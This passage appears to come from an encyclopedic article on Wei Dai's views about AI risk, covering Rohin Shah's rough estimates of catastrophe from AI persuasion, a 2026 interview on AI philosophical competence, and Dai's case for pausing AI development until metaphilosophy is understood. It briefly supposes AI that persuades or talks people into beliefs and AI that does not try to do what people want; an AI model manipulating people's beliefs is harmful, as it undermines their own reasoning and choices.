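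They also disagreed about how much this matters. Shah put the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI persuasion at very roughly one in a thousand, about a hundredth of his figure for AI that doesn't try to do what people want. He admitted that he had made these numbers up, but he thought the risk from persuasion was low partly because people would have to use AI for persuasion, defences would have to fail, and the damage would have to be existential. Dai thought the risk from AI that doesn't try to do what people want was between one and five times as large as the risk from AI persuasion.

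Dai discussed the subject again in a 2026 interview with Fin Moorhouse of Forethought. They asked whether leading AIs' philosophical and strategic competence will inevitably lag behind their ability in coding, mathematics and science. One reason to expect a lag is that developers can test a program automatically and train the AI on the result, but can't do this with philosophy. Dai and Moorhouse also asked whether a good future requires people to converge in philosophy, or whether well-designed institutions would be enough.

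Dai has argued for pausing AI development, probably for decades, until people understand metaphilosophy. He hopes metaphilosophy could become about as uncontroversial as the standards of mathematics and science, so that AI could use it to correct people's reasoning without forcing a disputed view on them. One critic doubts this because many people will judge a theory of good reasoning by whether it contradicts what they already believe. Others think the goal is far too broad and worry that an impossible standard could justify a pause with serious downsides.

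Dai accepts that there may be no good theory, but he would find that very strange. Many people say that morality is subjective, but hardly any of them think that this claim is itself subjective. He also thinks people might accept a theory before anyone has worked out which of their beliefs it undermines. For example, home-schooling parents in the year 3000 might agree to general rules of good reasoning and learn only much later what those rules imply about their faith. They would then have to choose between their faith and the rules, and an AI that had learned to argue well could probably talk them into either.
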